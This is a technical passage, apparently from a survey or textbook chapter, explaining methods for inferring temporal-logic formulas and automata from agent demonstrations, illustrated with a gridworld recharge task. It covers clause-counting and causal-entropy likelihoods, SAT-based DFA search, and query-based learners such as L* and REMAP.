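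When all the examples are positive, meaning that they all satisfy the unknown formula, a preference for short formulas leads to *true*, and a preference for restrictive ones leads to a formula that merely lists the examples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of formula learning, calls this problem ill-posed. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) caps the size of the formula, which excludes the list. Among the formulas within the cap that accept every example, the algorithm looks for one that no other implies, which excludes *true*. But the answer depends on the cap, and a single demonstration that violates the agent's real goal rules that goal out.

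A probabilistic score can tolerate errors in the demonstrations. It needs a likelihood that favours restrictive formulas, and a prior or a limited set of candidates to prevent the formula from simply listing the demonstrations.

### Counting clauses

Suppose a demonstrator picks traces at random from those its goal accepts. If one candidate formula accepts 1,000 traces and another accepts 100 of these, any trace that both accept is ten times as probable under the narrower formula. After five such demonstrations, the factor is 100,000. But a single demonstration that the narrower formula doesn't accept rules that formula out. This preference for the narrower of two formulas that fit all the demonstrations is an example of the size principle, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described in 2000.

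Counting the acceptable traces requires a model of the environment. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, count clauses instead. Each of their candidates fits one template:

$$\varphi = \bigwedge_{\tau} G\,\tau \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{w} \big(\pi_w \rightarrow F\,\omega_w\big) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{(v,w)} \big(\pi_v \rightarrow (\neg\omega_w\; U\; \omega_v)\big).$$

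The global clauses $G\,\tau$ list facts that must always hold, such as "not on red". If the condition $\pi_w$ holds, an eventual clause requires the agent to complete subtask $w$, which makes $\omega_w$ true. An ordering clause forbids completing $w$ before $v$. The user supplies all the propositions, so the method only has to decide which clauses to include.

The template can express only part of the recharge task. "Never red" is a global clause and "reach yellow" is an eventual one, but no clause expresses the drying rule. The conditions $\pi$ have no temporal operator in front of them, so they describe only the start of the episode, whereas an agent can get wet at any time. The closest available clause is "brown before yellow". This accepts the trace brown, blue, yellow, in which the agent recharges while wet, and rejects a dry agent that goes straight to the charger. The first section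 described an agent that had learned the fixed sequence of water, brown and yellow instead of the drying rule. The template can express that order but not the rule, so an investigator who used it could not conclude that an agent had learned the rule, whatever the demonstrations showed.

The prior is a procedure for generating formulas at random. Each possible global or eventual clause goes in with probability 0.8. For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues tried three procedures:

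- *Single sequence:* shuffle all the subtasks into one order.
- *Chains:* shuffle the subtasks, then cut the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Subtasks in different chains can come in any order.
- *Trees:* arrange the subtasks in trees, where each must precede everything below it but siblings can come in any order.

None of these priors favours short formulas. A global or eventual clause is four times as likely to be included as left out. With five subtasks, the chains prior gives a probability of $0.7^4 = 0.24$ that all five form a single sequence, and only $0.3^4 = 0.008$ that they have no ordering. Protection against overfitting comes mainly from the template, which has no clause that can single out an individual trace.

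The likelihood applies the size principle to the clauses. If a formula has $N$ clauses, each can be true or false of a trace, which gives $2^N$ outcomes. Shah and colleagues treat these as equally probable in the absence of other information, and only one of them satisfies the formula. For a trace $\xi$ that satisfies $\varphi_1$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\xi \mid \varphi_1)}{P(\xi \mid \varphi_2)} = \begin{cases} 2^{N_1}/2^{N_2} & \text{if } \xi \text{ also satisfies } \varphi_2 \\ 2^{N_1}/\varepsilon & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

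An extra clause that holds doubles the likelihood of each demonstration, so it multiplies the likelihood of ten demonstrations by about 1,000. Shah and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ intending one violation to cancel the support of four satisfying demonstrations.

Counting clauses is a crude substitute for counting traces. A fixed order of four subtasks contains six pairwise ordering clauses, so it multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration by 64, although a random order would match it with probability 1/24. The method also ignores what the environment forces the agent to do. If every path to the charger crosses water, which is labelled blue, the clause "eventually blue" still doubles the likelihood of each demonstration.

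### How well the template method worked

There are too many possible formulas to score them all. Shah and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk over formulas that in the long run visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. They drew 10,000 samples and treated the first 100 as a warm-up. The resulting distribution over formulas shows which formula is most probable and how confident the investigator should be.

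Shah and colleagues ran synthetic tests in which an agent moved around a two-dimensional space, avoided five threats and visited four or five points. They knew the true formula and measured its overlap with the inferred one, calculated as the number of clauses in both formulas divided by the number in either.

| Required order | Result |
|---|---|
| Four points in a fixed sequence | The chains prior recovered the exact formula from the larger training sets; the trees prior had not done so with 30 demonstrations |
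| Three of five points in sequence, the others at any time | With 10 or more demonstrations, both priors ranked the true formula in the top five |
| Five points in any order | With 10 or more demonstrations, both priors ranked the true formula first |

On the four-point task, Shah and colleagues tried a likelihood that gave every satisfied formula the same value, regardless of its size. It did worse because it left most of the probability on simple, uninformative formulas with a high prior. This is direct evidence that the size principle contributes to the result. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

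They then recorded 71 demonstrations of six people setting a table with up to eight pieces. The rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, put out every piece the meal required, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the trees prior and all 71 demonstrations, the top formula contained one extra rule, that the fork must go down before the spoon.

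Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke the rule to place the fork first. If each violation cancels four of the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule, 51 still support it. Nobody had told the participants to place the fork first, so this was presumably a habit. A habit affects the likelihood in the same way as a requirement, because both make a clause true far more than half the time.

### Comparing the agent with random actions

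Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced the guess of $2^N$ equal outcomes with the actual chance that random actions would satisfy the formula. They begin with a demonstrator that satisfies its goal $\varphi$ with probability $\bar\varphi$. Many distributions over traces have that success rate, and they choose the one with the maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the success rate and the environment's dynamics. Let $w(\xi)$ be the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the trace. The maximum entropy distribution is

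$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = \frac{w(\xi)\, e^{\lambda \varphi(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $\varphi(\xi)$ is 1 or 0 as before. The constants $\lambda$ and $Z$ have to make the probabilities sum to 1 and produce the right success rate. Write $W_\varphi$ for the total weight of the traces that satisfy the formula and $W_{\neg\varphi}$ for the total weight of the rest. Then

$$\frac{e^{\lambda} W_\varphi}{Z} = \bar\varphi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{W_{\neg\varphi}}{Z} = 1 - \bar\varphi.$$

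Solving these for $e^\lambda$ and $Z$ gives a satisfying trace the probability $w(\xi)\,\bar\varphi / W_\varphi$, and a failing trace the probability $w(\xi)(1-\bar\varphi)/W_{\neg\varphi}$. An agent that chose every action uniformly at random would produce $\xi$ with probability $\rho(\xi) = w(\xi)/(W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi})$. It would satisfy the formula with probability $\tilde\varphi = W_\varphi/(W_\varphi + W_{\neg\varphi})$. In these terms,

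$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = \rho(\xi) \times \begin{cases} \bar\varphi / \tilde\varphi & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ (1-\bar\varphi)/(1-\tilde\varphi) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The factor $\rho(\xi)$ is the same for every formula, so it cancels in a comparison. If the investigator estimates $\bar\varphi$ by the share of the $n$ demonstrations that satisfy the formula, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

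$$n \left[\, \bar\varphi \ln \frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi} + (1-\bar\varphi) \ln \frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi} \,\right].$$

The bracketed term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's success rate and that of random actions. A formula and its negation get the same value, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude any formula that the agent satisfies less often than random actions would.

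Suppose that 9 of 10 demonstrations satisfy a formula. If random actions satisfy it 5% of the time, each demonstration is worth

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.38 \text{ nats.}$$

A formula that random actions satisfy 50% of the time scores 0.37 nats per demonstration. Over ten demonstrations, the harder formula scores about 20 nats more, so the data favour it by about $5 \times 10^8$ to 1. The formula *true* scores zero because every agent satisfies it.

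The clause-counting likelihood is a special case. If the agent never fails, the bracket reduces to $\ln(1/\tilde\varphi)$, and setting $\tilde\varphi = 2^{-N}$ gives $N \ln 2$, a doubling for each clause. Using the true random rate instead removes the credit for events the environment forces on the agent. For example, if every path to the charger crosses water, "eventually yellow" and "eventually yellow and eventually blue" accept the same possible traces, so they score the same.

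This likelihood still overfits if any set of traces can be a candidate. If ten demonstrations follow ten different routes of ten moves each, with no wind, random actions follow one of those routes with probability $10/4^{10}$, or about $10^{-5}$. A formula that lists the ten routes therefore gains 11.6 nats per demonstration, or 116 in total. The formula that random actions satisfy 5% of the time gains only 24 in total.

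A prior that favours shorter descriptions can correct this. Writing out the ten routes takes 100 choices among four moves, or 139 nats, which is more than the list gains in log-likelihood. Adding more routes does not help, since each adds at least as many nats to the description as to the log-likelihood. The past-time formula for the recharge task has 17 symbols, each chosen from about 12, so its description takes about 42 nats. It gains 2.38 nats per demonstration over *true*, so it would score higher than *true* after 18 demonstrations.

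Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead limited the candidates. In their test, a robot was given the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 possible extra rules, each beginning with "historically" or "once". Calculating $\tilde\varphi$ is a hard counting problem, so they used the implications between rules to reduce the number of calculations. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the first, narrower rule scores at least as well. The search therefore began with the narrowest rules and scored a broader one only if more demonstrations satisfied it. It needed 172 calculations of $\tilde\varphi$, took about 95 seconds, and returned exactly the drying rule. This was a single test in which the answer was among the candidates and an operator had chosen the demonstrations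 to teach it.

### Separating the agent's choices from luck

The maximum entropy distribution raises the probability of every successful trace, including those that succeed because of a favourable wind, as if the agent could control the wind. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) therefore restricts the method to deterministic environments or to agents that fix all their actions in advance.

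A single move is enough to show the problem. An agent stands directly west of a charger with one step left. If it goes east, it recharges unless a gust, which has probability 1/32, pushes it aside. The other three moves always fail. Suppose that agents who want to recharge succeed 90% of the time, and that this agent goes east but is pushed aside by the gust. Its choice is good evidence that it wanted to recharge. However, random actions succeed with probability $\tilde\varphi = \tfrac14 \times \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 0.242$, so the formula above multiplies the likelihood of this failed trace by $0.1/0.758 \approx 0.13$, which counts against the correct goal by a factor of more than seven. Under this model, an agent that wants to recharge and moves east meets the gust only about once in 870 attempts, although the gust's actual probability is 1/32 whatever the agent wants.

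The causal version applies entropy only to the agent's choices, given what the environment has done so far. It uses the maximum causal entropy policy from the first section, in which $\ln \pi(a \mid \xi_t) = Q(\xi_t, a) - V(\xi_t)$. For a history $\xi_t$ after $t$ steps of an episode of length $\tau$, the soft Bellman equations give $Q$ and $V$:

$$Q(\xi_t, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[\,V(\xi_{t+1}) \mid \xi_t, a\,\big],$$

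$$V(\xi_t) = \begin{cases} \theta\,\varphi(\xi_t) & \text{if } t = \tau \\ \ln \sum_a e^{Q(\xi_t,a)} & \text{if } t < \tau.\end{cases}$$

The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. It takes an ordinary average over the wind, which the agent cannot control, and a soft maximum over the agent's actions. The number $\theta$ measures how reliably the agent pursues its goal. Success becomes more likely as $\theta$ rises, so a binary search can find the value that matches the observed success rate.

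In the example, $\theta \approx 3.8$ gives a 90% success rate, and the agent then goes east with probability 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a random agent. The 1/32 chance of the gust is the same for both agents and cancels, so the failed trace now favours the goal of recharging by a factor of $0.93/0.25 \approx 3.7$.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia found the same reversal in a 15-step gridworld, where the only demonstration was a failed attempt. Under the causal model, the task the agent was attempting was more than three times as likely as any alternative, including *true*. The older model ranked it below all of them.

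### Making the causal calculation tractable

The equations are defined over histories, so the curse of history described earlier applies to them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid it with a binary decision diagram, a compact way to store a yes-or-no function of a string of bits. They encode each action as bits and each random outcome as coin flips. For example, a gust with probability 1/32 corresponds to one particular result of five flips. Whether an episode satisfies the formula is then a yes-or-no function of the whole string.

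One can picture the diagram as a tree of all possible strings, with identical subtrees merged and a choice removed if all its branches lead to the same place. For example, once the agent has touched lava, nothing it does can make the episode succeed, so the rest of that branch shrinks to a single "no". Four actions of equal value $v$ have a soft maximum of $v + \ln 4$, so the algorithm adds $\ln 4$ for each removed choice of action. Averages over random outcomes need no correction. In practice, the program combines smaller diagrams and never builds the full tree.

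If $q$ is the number of coin flips per move and $S_\varphi$ is the set of nodes in an automaton that checks the formula, the diagram has at most

$$\tau\,(\log_2|A| + q) \cdot 2^q\,|A|\,|S|\,|S_\varphi|$$

nodes. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the episode, where the tree grows exponentially. An investigator who already had the automaton could run the same equations on the product process with a step counter added. The diagram is often smaller, and merging the subtrees removes memory that makes no difference.

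Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on six unlabelled demonstrations of the recharge task on an 8-by-8 grid, with a limit of 10 steps. In one of them, the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. They scored eight candidates and fitted $\theta$ separately for each. The diagrams had between 523 and 1,913 nodes, except the one for *true*, which needs only one. Each took two seconds or less to build.

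| Candidate | Log-likelihood relative to *true* |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scored highest, by 12 nats (a factor of about 160,000), despite the failed demonstration. Its score is not the sum of its clauses' separate scores. "Avoid lava" and "don't recharge while wet" each explain the behaviour worse than random movement does, probably because an agent with only one of these aims would have no reason to head for the charger. A search that discarded every clause that scored poorly alone would lose two of the task's three parts.

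This evidence about the likelihood is encouraging, but it comes from a small grid and eight hand-picked candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to choose candidates and set the prior, which they consider essential for avoiding overfitting.

### Using costs or labels instead

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) rules out weak formulas by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstration satisfies the unknown formula, and its cost, such as path length, is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible cost of satisfying that formula. Any trajectory that costs less than $1/(1+\delta)$ times as much as the demonstration must then violate the formula, because it costs less than this minimum.

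The algorithm proposes a formula of the smallest size that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a trajectory that satisfies it at a cost below this threshold. If it finds one, it adds the trajectory as a negative example and tries again. When no formula of the current size remains, it allows a larger one.

In the recharge task, suppose the agent crosses water and reaches X in four moves, then takes five more to visit brown and return to yellow, for a total of nine. The candidate "avoid red and reach yellow" would have allowed it to step east from X and finish in five moves in total. With $\delta = 0.7$ the threshold is $9/1.7 \approx 5.3$, so the shorter path rules out the candidate. If the agent had needed ten moves to reach X, the two paths would have had 15 and 11 moves. The threshold would then be 8.8, and the same detour would no longer rule out the candidate. The causal likelihood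 avoids this weakness because it scores each decision separately.

Chou and colleagues also learn where the propositions hold, using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal path must satisfy. For example, if a path bends around a seemingly empty patch of floor, these conditions can help locate the edge of a region that the demonstrator was avoiding.

In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. The algorithm could not infer from one demonstration that coffee had to come before the goal, because the most efficient route visited them in that order anyway. It could infer this after a demonstration on a second map, where the robot had to double back for the coffee. In another test, the algorithm learned a drink-serving task for a seven-jointed robot arm from two human demonstrations, with $\delta = 0.7$. It needed three rounds of about 30 minutes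 each, and left two irrelevant regions out of the formula even though both demonstrations passed through one of them.

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) presents an algorithm that takes traces already labelled good or bad and finds the smallest temporal formula that accepts all the good ones and rejects all the bad ones. For each size $n$, the algorithm writes a propositional formula whose variables describe an unknown temporal formula with $n$ subformulas. These variables encode the main operator or proposition of each subformula, how the subformulas connect, and whether each one holds at each position of each trace. A SAT solver then either finds true and false values for the variables that satisfy the propositional formula or shows that none exist, in which case the algorithm tries $n+1$.

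Here the bad traces count against overly permissive formulas, as the size principle does elsewhere. If the good trace is blue, brown, yellow and the bad one is blue, yellow, then "eventually brown" is one of the smallest formulas that separate them. Adding brown, blue, yellow as a bad trace rules that formula out. The learner finds the drying rule only if someone supplies enough near misses of this kind.

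Neider and Gavran tested the algorithm on 192 synthetic samples of 50 to 5,000 traces. It often ran out of time on samples of more than about 2,000 traces. A faster version solves small subsets and joins the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With subsets of three good and three bad traces, it finished on all 192 samples, and its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the original algorithm's. Both versions must fit the sample perfectly, so one wrong label can distort the result. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method that allows the formula to misclassify some examples.

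### Choosing a score when only behaviour is available

An investigator who has only an agent's behaviour has no labels. A failed attempt looks like any other episode, and using the training reward to label episodes would recover the designers' goal, as in the previous section. Traces from a random agent are poor negative examples, because some will satisfy the goal by accident. Chou and colleagues' method doesn't need labels, but it needs the general form of the agent's cost function and a limit on how inefficient the agent can be. A trained network isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit, and one long, aimless episode can exceed it.

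The maximum causal entropy likelihood is the best match because it can use unlabelled episodes and failed attempts, and it tolerates errors. It mainly requires a model of the environment, which an investigator with access to the training simulator can usually obtain. Without such a model, clause counting is a fallback if the template can express every goal under consideration.

Repeated episodes can still distort the causal score. Suppose two routes to the charger are equally good, and a deterministic network always takes the northern one. A formula that also requires the northern route gains a factor of about two from each episode, or about a million from twenty, because the likelihood treats the episodes as independent. But if all twenty began in the same place on the same map and wind never changed the agent's path, they record the same choice twenty times. The investigator should count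 such copies once, and collect new evidence by changing the starting square or the map.

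## Searching for an automaton when the needed memory is unknown

The maximum causal entropy likelihood can score any candidate goal, but a separate method has to propose the candidates. A template proposes them by fixing in advance what information a candidate can store. Automaton learning leaves open how many nodes the machine has and what each one records, so there are many more candidates. A DFA with four nodes that reads the four colours of the recharge task has $4^{16} \times 2^4$, or about $7 \times 10^{10}$, possible combinations of transitions and accepting nodes, although many of them describe the same task. Changing a single transition can also completely change the task the machine describes, so no gradient leads from one candidate to a better one.

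### Guessing which traces count as success

Finding a small DFA is much easier when each example trace is labelled as a success or failure, because a SAT solver can then look for the smallest DFA that agrees with the labels. Demonstrations have no such labels, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues guess them in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*. Each round of the search picks a trace and guesses a label for it that would make the agent's behaviour less surprising, then finds a small DFA that fits all the guesses so far.

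The search tries to minimise an energy,

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = -\ln P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \varphi).$$

The size is the length of the DFA's binary description, which depends mostly on its number of transitions. The second term, $h$, is the surprise of the demonstrations under the candidate. A low energy corresponds to a high posterior probability, and $\theta$ sets the weight of the evidence relative to the preference for small machines.

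A strip of four squares, coloured brown, white, X and yellow from west to east, illustrates the steps. A wet agent stands on X with five moves left. It can go only west or east, there is no wind, and a move west from the brown square leaves it in place. It goes west twice to the brown square and then east three times to the charger on the yellow square. Success is worth $\theta = 10$ in the soft Bellman equations of the previous section (a different $\theta$ from the one in the energy).

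The algorithm first merges the demonstrations into a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct prefix of a demonstration. A single demonstration produces a chain, and a second would branch off where the two first differ.

Next, the algorithm computes the demonstration's surprise under a candidate, here "avoid lava and recharge". Four routes reach the charger within five moves. The agent can step east immediately, or it can first go one square west and back, do that twice, or go all the way to brown and back. Under the agent model, these routes are equally probable and failures are negligible, so the demonstration has probability 1/4 and a surprise of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats.

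The algorithm then looks for a trace to relabel. Every other trace leaves the demonstration at some point $k$, called its pivot. Let $\mathbb{V}_k$ be the combined value of everything the agent could have done by leaving at $k$. The candidate affects the surprise only through these values, which are ordinary numbers, so the surprise has a derivative with respect to each of them:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial \mathbb{V}_k} = \sum_{(i,j)} n_{ij}\,\big(p_{ik} - p_{jk}\big).$$

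The sum runs over the agent's recorded moves. Here $n_{ij}$ counts how often the demonstrations go from point $i$ to point $j$, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that an agent starting at $i$ leaves the demonstrations at $k$. If the derivative is positive, the candidate makes the alternatives at $k$ too attractive. The algorithm then takes a trace that leaves at $k$ and that the candidate accepts, and marks it as a failure. If the derivative is negative, it takes a trace that the candidate rejects and marks it as a success.

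On the strip, most of the terms cancel, and the derivative at each point before the end is the probability of leaving the path there. This is 1/4 at X, where the agent could have stepped east, and 1/2 at the white square, where two of the four routes turn back before reaching brown. The algorithm tends to pick pivots with large derivatives, so it picks the white square and samples a route such as west, east, east. The labels on this route, ignoring white squares, are blue then yellow, and the algorithm marks that sequence as a failure.

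A SAT solver now lists the 20 smallest DFAs that fit the labels, and the algorithm draws one, with smaller DFAs more likely. Suppose every candidate must require recharging and forbid lava. One of the smallest that also rejects the trace (blue, yellow) makes any contact with water a permanent failure. Under this candidate, an agent that is already wet can't succeed whatever it does, so all 14 possible traces are equally likely and the surprise rises to $\ln 14 \approx 2.64$ nats. The derivative at the end of the demonstration is $1/14 - 1 \approx -0.93$, the largest in magnitude, so the algorithm labels the demonstration itself (blue, brown, yellow) a success in the next round.

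The four-node recharge DFA fits both labels. It reduces the surprise to less than 0.001 nats, because a wet agent now has only one route that works. But a DFA for the fixed sequence "brown, then yellow" also fits both labels, with the same number of nodes and one transition fewer. The two goals require the same route once the agent reaches the water. A second demonstration, in which a dry agent goes straight to the charger, would distinguish them.

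The search uses simulated annealing because it had to pass through a worse candidate to reach this one. It always accepts a candidate with lower energy, and accepts one whose energy is higher by $\Delta U$ with probability $e^{-\Delta U/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts near 101 and falls by 1 each round. A candidate whose energy is higher by 10 has a 91% chance of being accepted at the start, but less than 0.01% when $T$ reaches 1. Every 10 rounds, the search returns to the labels that produced one of the best candidates so far. If two guessed labels conflict, the newer one replaces the older one.

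On a strip this short, the saving of 1.39 nats would not offset the penalty for the recharge DFA's extra transitions, so the simpler goal would still have the lower energy. A larger grid has many more ways to recharge without drying off, so the same detour is stronger evidence there.

Redundant actions can mislead the method. In the corner of a grid, for example, moving into either wall leaves the agent where it is. If the agent makes one of these moves, the algorithm counts the other as a rejected alternative, although both lead to the same future. It may then mark a good trace as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent until some candidate gives them different values.

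### How well the guided search worked

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments on the 8-by-8 recharge grid, with a limit of 15 steps. In the first, the search received two complete demonstrations, one by an agent that went directly to the charger and one by an agent that slipped into the water and dried off. Any DFA over the four colours was a candidate. In the second, the search received only an unfinished demonstration by the agent that slipped, and all the candidates required recharging and avoiding lava.

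One baseline went through the DFAs in order of size and, unlike the guided search, could be restricted to machines that accepted the demonstrations. The other baseline was the guided search with pivots chosen uniformly at random, though it still used the sign of the derivative to decide which label to guess.

| Experiment | Guided search | Random pivots | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations, any DFA | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
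| One unfinished demonstration, part of the task given | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

The guided search found DFAs with lower energy in far fewer rounds than either baseline, and needed fewer than six rounds in the second experiment. In the first, the energy dropped sharply at round 15, when the search found a DFA in which lava causes permanent failure. Most of the running time went into planning for each new DFA, and the guided search often returned to DFAs it had already tried, so comparing running times would favour it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore compare the methods by rounds.

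The best DFA in each experiment contained the drying rule. Both differed from the true machine in transitions that hardly affect behaviour on this map within 15 steps, and many of the variants had the same energy. No search can correct these transitions, because the demonstrations lack the necessary information. For example, demonstrations on a map without lava could not show that the agent avoids it.

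To help the search, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also removed white tiles from the labelled traces and merged repeated colours, so that blue, blue, brown became blue, brown. They found this necessary to get good results from the random-pivot baseline. This preprocessing suits the recharge task, where the number of steps in the water makes no difference, but it would hide a goal that depends on that number. The evidence comes from two experiments on one small grid, with well-chosen propositions supplied in advance.

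### Learning an automaton by asking questions

If a teacher can say which traces are successes, the learner can query the teacher instead of guessing. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) finds the smallest DFA for an unknown set of traces using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a particular trace belongs to the set. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a trace that the DFA misclassifies.

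L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a trace and each column for a continuation. The entry is 1 if the trace followed by the continuation is a success, and 0 otherwise. Two traces with different rows must lead to different nodes, and L* treats traces with equal rows as leading to the same node until it finds evidence that they don't. Each column's continuation distinguishes two classes of history, as in the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

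In the recharge task without lava or white tiles, the first visit to yellow decides the outcome. L* starts its table with the empty trace as a main row and the empty continuation as a column. The empty trace, blue and brown score 0, but yellow scores 1. A table is closed if every one-step extension of a main row has the same entries as some main row. Yellow's entry matches no main row, so L* adds yellow as one. The table now gives a two-node DFA for "eventually yellow", which the teacher rejects with the counterexample blue, yellow.

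L* adds the counterexample and its beginning, blue, as main rows. The empty trace and blue have equal rows, but adding yellow to each gives a success in the first case and a failure in the second. The table is therefore not consistent, which would require equal rows to stay equal after any further label. L* repairs it by adding the continuation "yellow". The same problem then arises between blue and blue, yellow, because a brown tile followed by yellow rescues the first but not the second. Adding the continuation "brown, yellow" gives this table:

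| Trace so far | stop here | then yellow | then brown, yellow | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Main rows* | | | | |
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dry |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wet |
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | Done |
| blue, yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| *Some one-step extensions* | | | | |
| brown | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dry |
| blue, blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wet |
| blue, brown | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dry |

The four distinct rows are the nodes of the recharge DFA, and the extensions give its transitions. For example, brown leads from Wet to Dry because the row for "blue, brown" equals the row for the empty trace. The whole run takes 31 membership queries and two equivalence queries. L* added the Wet node without being given a *wet* bit, after finding that two traces with the same outcome so far had different outcomes after the same continuation.

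In general, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of nodes. The equivalence query is the harder one to answer in practice. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) approximates it with a finite set of test traces and counts the machine as correct if none of them exposes an error. A finite set of tests can be conclusive only if the investigator knows an upper limit on the number of nodes.

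### Combining queries with inverse reinforcement learning

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses L* to find the memory and IRL to find the reward. Each membership query is a sequence of subgoals that a demonstrator carries out in the environment, which reports whether the task is complete. If it is, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of that sequence. When L* proposes a DFA, the algorithm forms the product process and trains a neural network to give a reward for each combination of state, DFA node and action.

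In place of the equivalence query, the algorithm derives a policy from the learned reward and measures how often the policy completes the task. If the success rate levels off below a threshold, the algorithm simulates episodes until it finds one that the DFA classifies incorrectly, and L* continues with that episode as a counterexample.

Memarian and colleagues tested this with a simulated aircraft that flies over a grid containing four types of region. In the hardest of three tasks, the aircraft had to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order was a permanent failure. The algorithm found the right DFA for every task within three rounds. One of its earlier guesses for the hardest task accepted the correct sequence but also allowed the aircraft to recover from a mistake, so the reward would have been wrong after an error.

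They compared the method with IRL without memory and IRL with four bits of memory recording which types of region the aircraft had visited. The table shows the mean share of successful episodes on 10 new random maps.

| Memory | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Four "has visited" bits | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Learned DFA | 0.95 | above 0.89 | 0.96 |

IRL without memory almost never succeeded. The hand-picked bits did nearly as well as the learned DFA on the first two tasks but failed on the third. Memarian and colleagues attribute this failure to the repeated visit to region 0. A "has visited" bit does not change when the aircraft enters a region a second time. The "has ever been wet" bit had the same weakness.

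The comparison is somewhat uneven because the DFA was learned using answers from the environment that the baselines never received. It shows how much the right memory helps IRL, but not that demonstrations alone would have been enough to infer that memory.

### Asking for comparisons, and choosing what to ask

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to use such comparisons in an algorithm called REMAP. In a preference query, the teacher says which of two traces is better, or that they are equally good.

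REMAP fills the observation table with one variable per trace. If the teacher judges two traces equally good, the algorithm merges their variables. Otherwise, it records which variable is greater. In the recharge task, it would learn that "yellow" is better than "blue, yellow", and that "blue, yellow" is as good as the empty trace. Once enough variables have merged, the table is closed and consistent in the same sense as before, and gives a machine whose outputs are still unknown. A constraint solver then finds numbers for these outputs that fit the recorded order.

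Ordering outcomes by preference does not determine their reward values. In the coffee task from the first section, preferences show that strong coffee is better than weak, but not that it is worth twice as much. REMAP gets this information from equivalence queries, in which the teacher returns the correct value of each counterexample. REMAP is also given the possible reward values in advance.

If the teacher answers exactly and consistently, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. It needs at most $n + v - 1$ equivalence queries for a machine with $n$ nodes and $v$ possible values. Learning from comparisons takes somewhat more queries than learning from direct answers. In the experiments, a table with $N$ different traces needed about $0.21\, N \ln N$ comparisons, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 traces, where L* would need 1,000 membership queries.

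The teacher can also check a machine on random traces instead of exactly. For the $k$-th check, the number of samples must be at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln \frac{1}{d} + k \ln 2\right)$$

to ensure, with probability at least $1-d$, that the final machine misclassifies no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of traces. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, the first check takes 369 traces. The guarantee holds only for traces drawn the same way as the samples. If they rarely contain water followed by yellow, a machine without the drying rule can pass.

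Hsiung and colleagues ran this version 100 times on each of 14 tasks in two gridworlds, and the share of exactly correct machines approached 1 as the number of samples increased. The teacher in these tests was a program that had access to the true reward machine, so the results do not show how REMAP would perform if people gave inconsistent answers.

In L* and REMAP, the learner asks whatever questions its table requires. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot instead asks the question whose answer is most uncertain given the current evidence. It starts with two demonstrations and uses clause counting to compute a probability for each formula that fits the template from the previous section. It then performs the task in the way whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5, and a person accepts or rejects the result.

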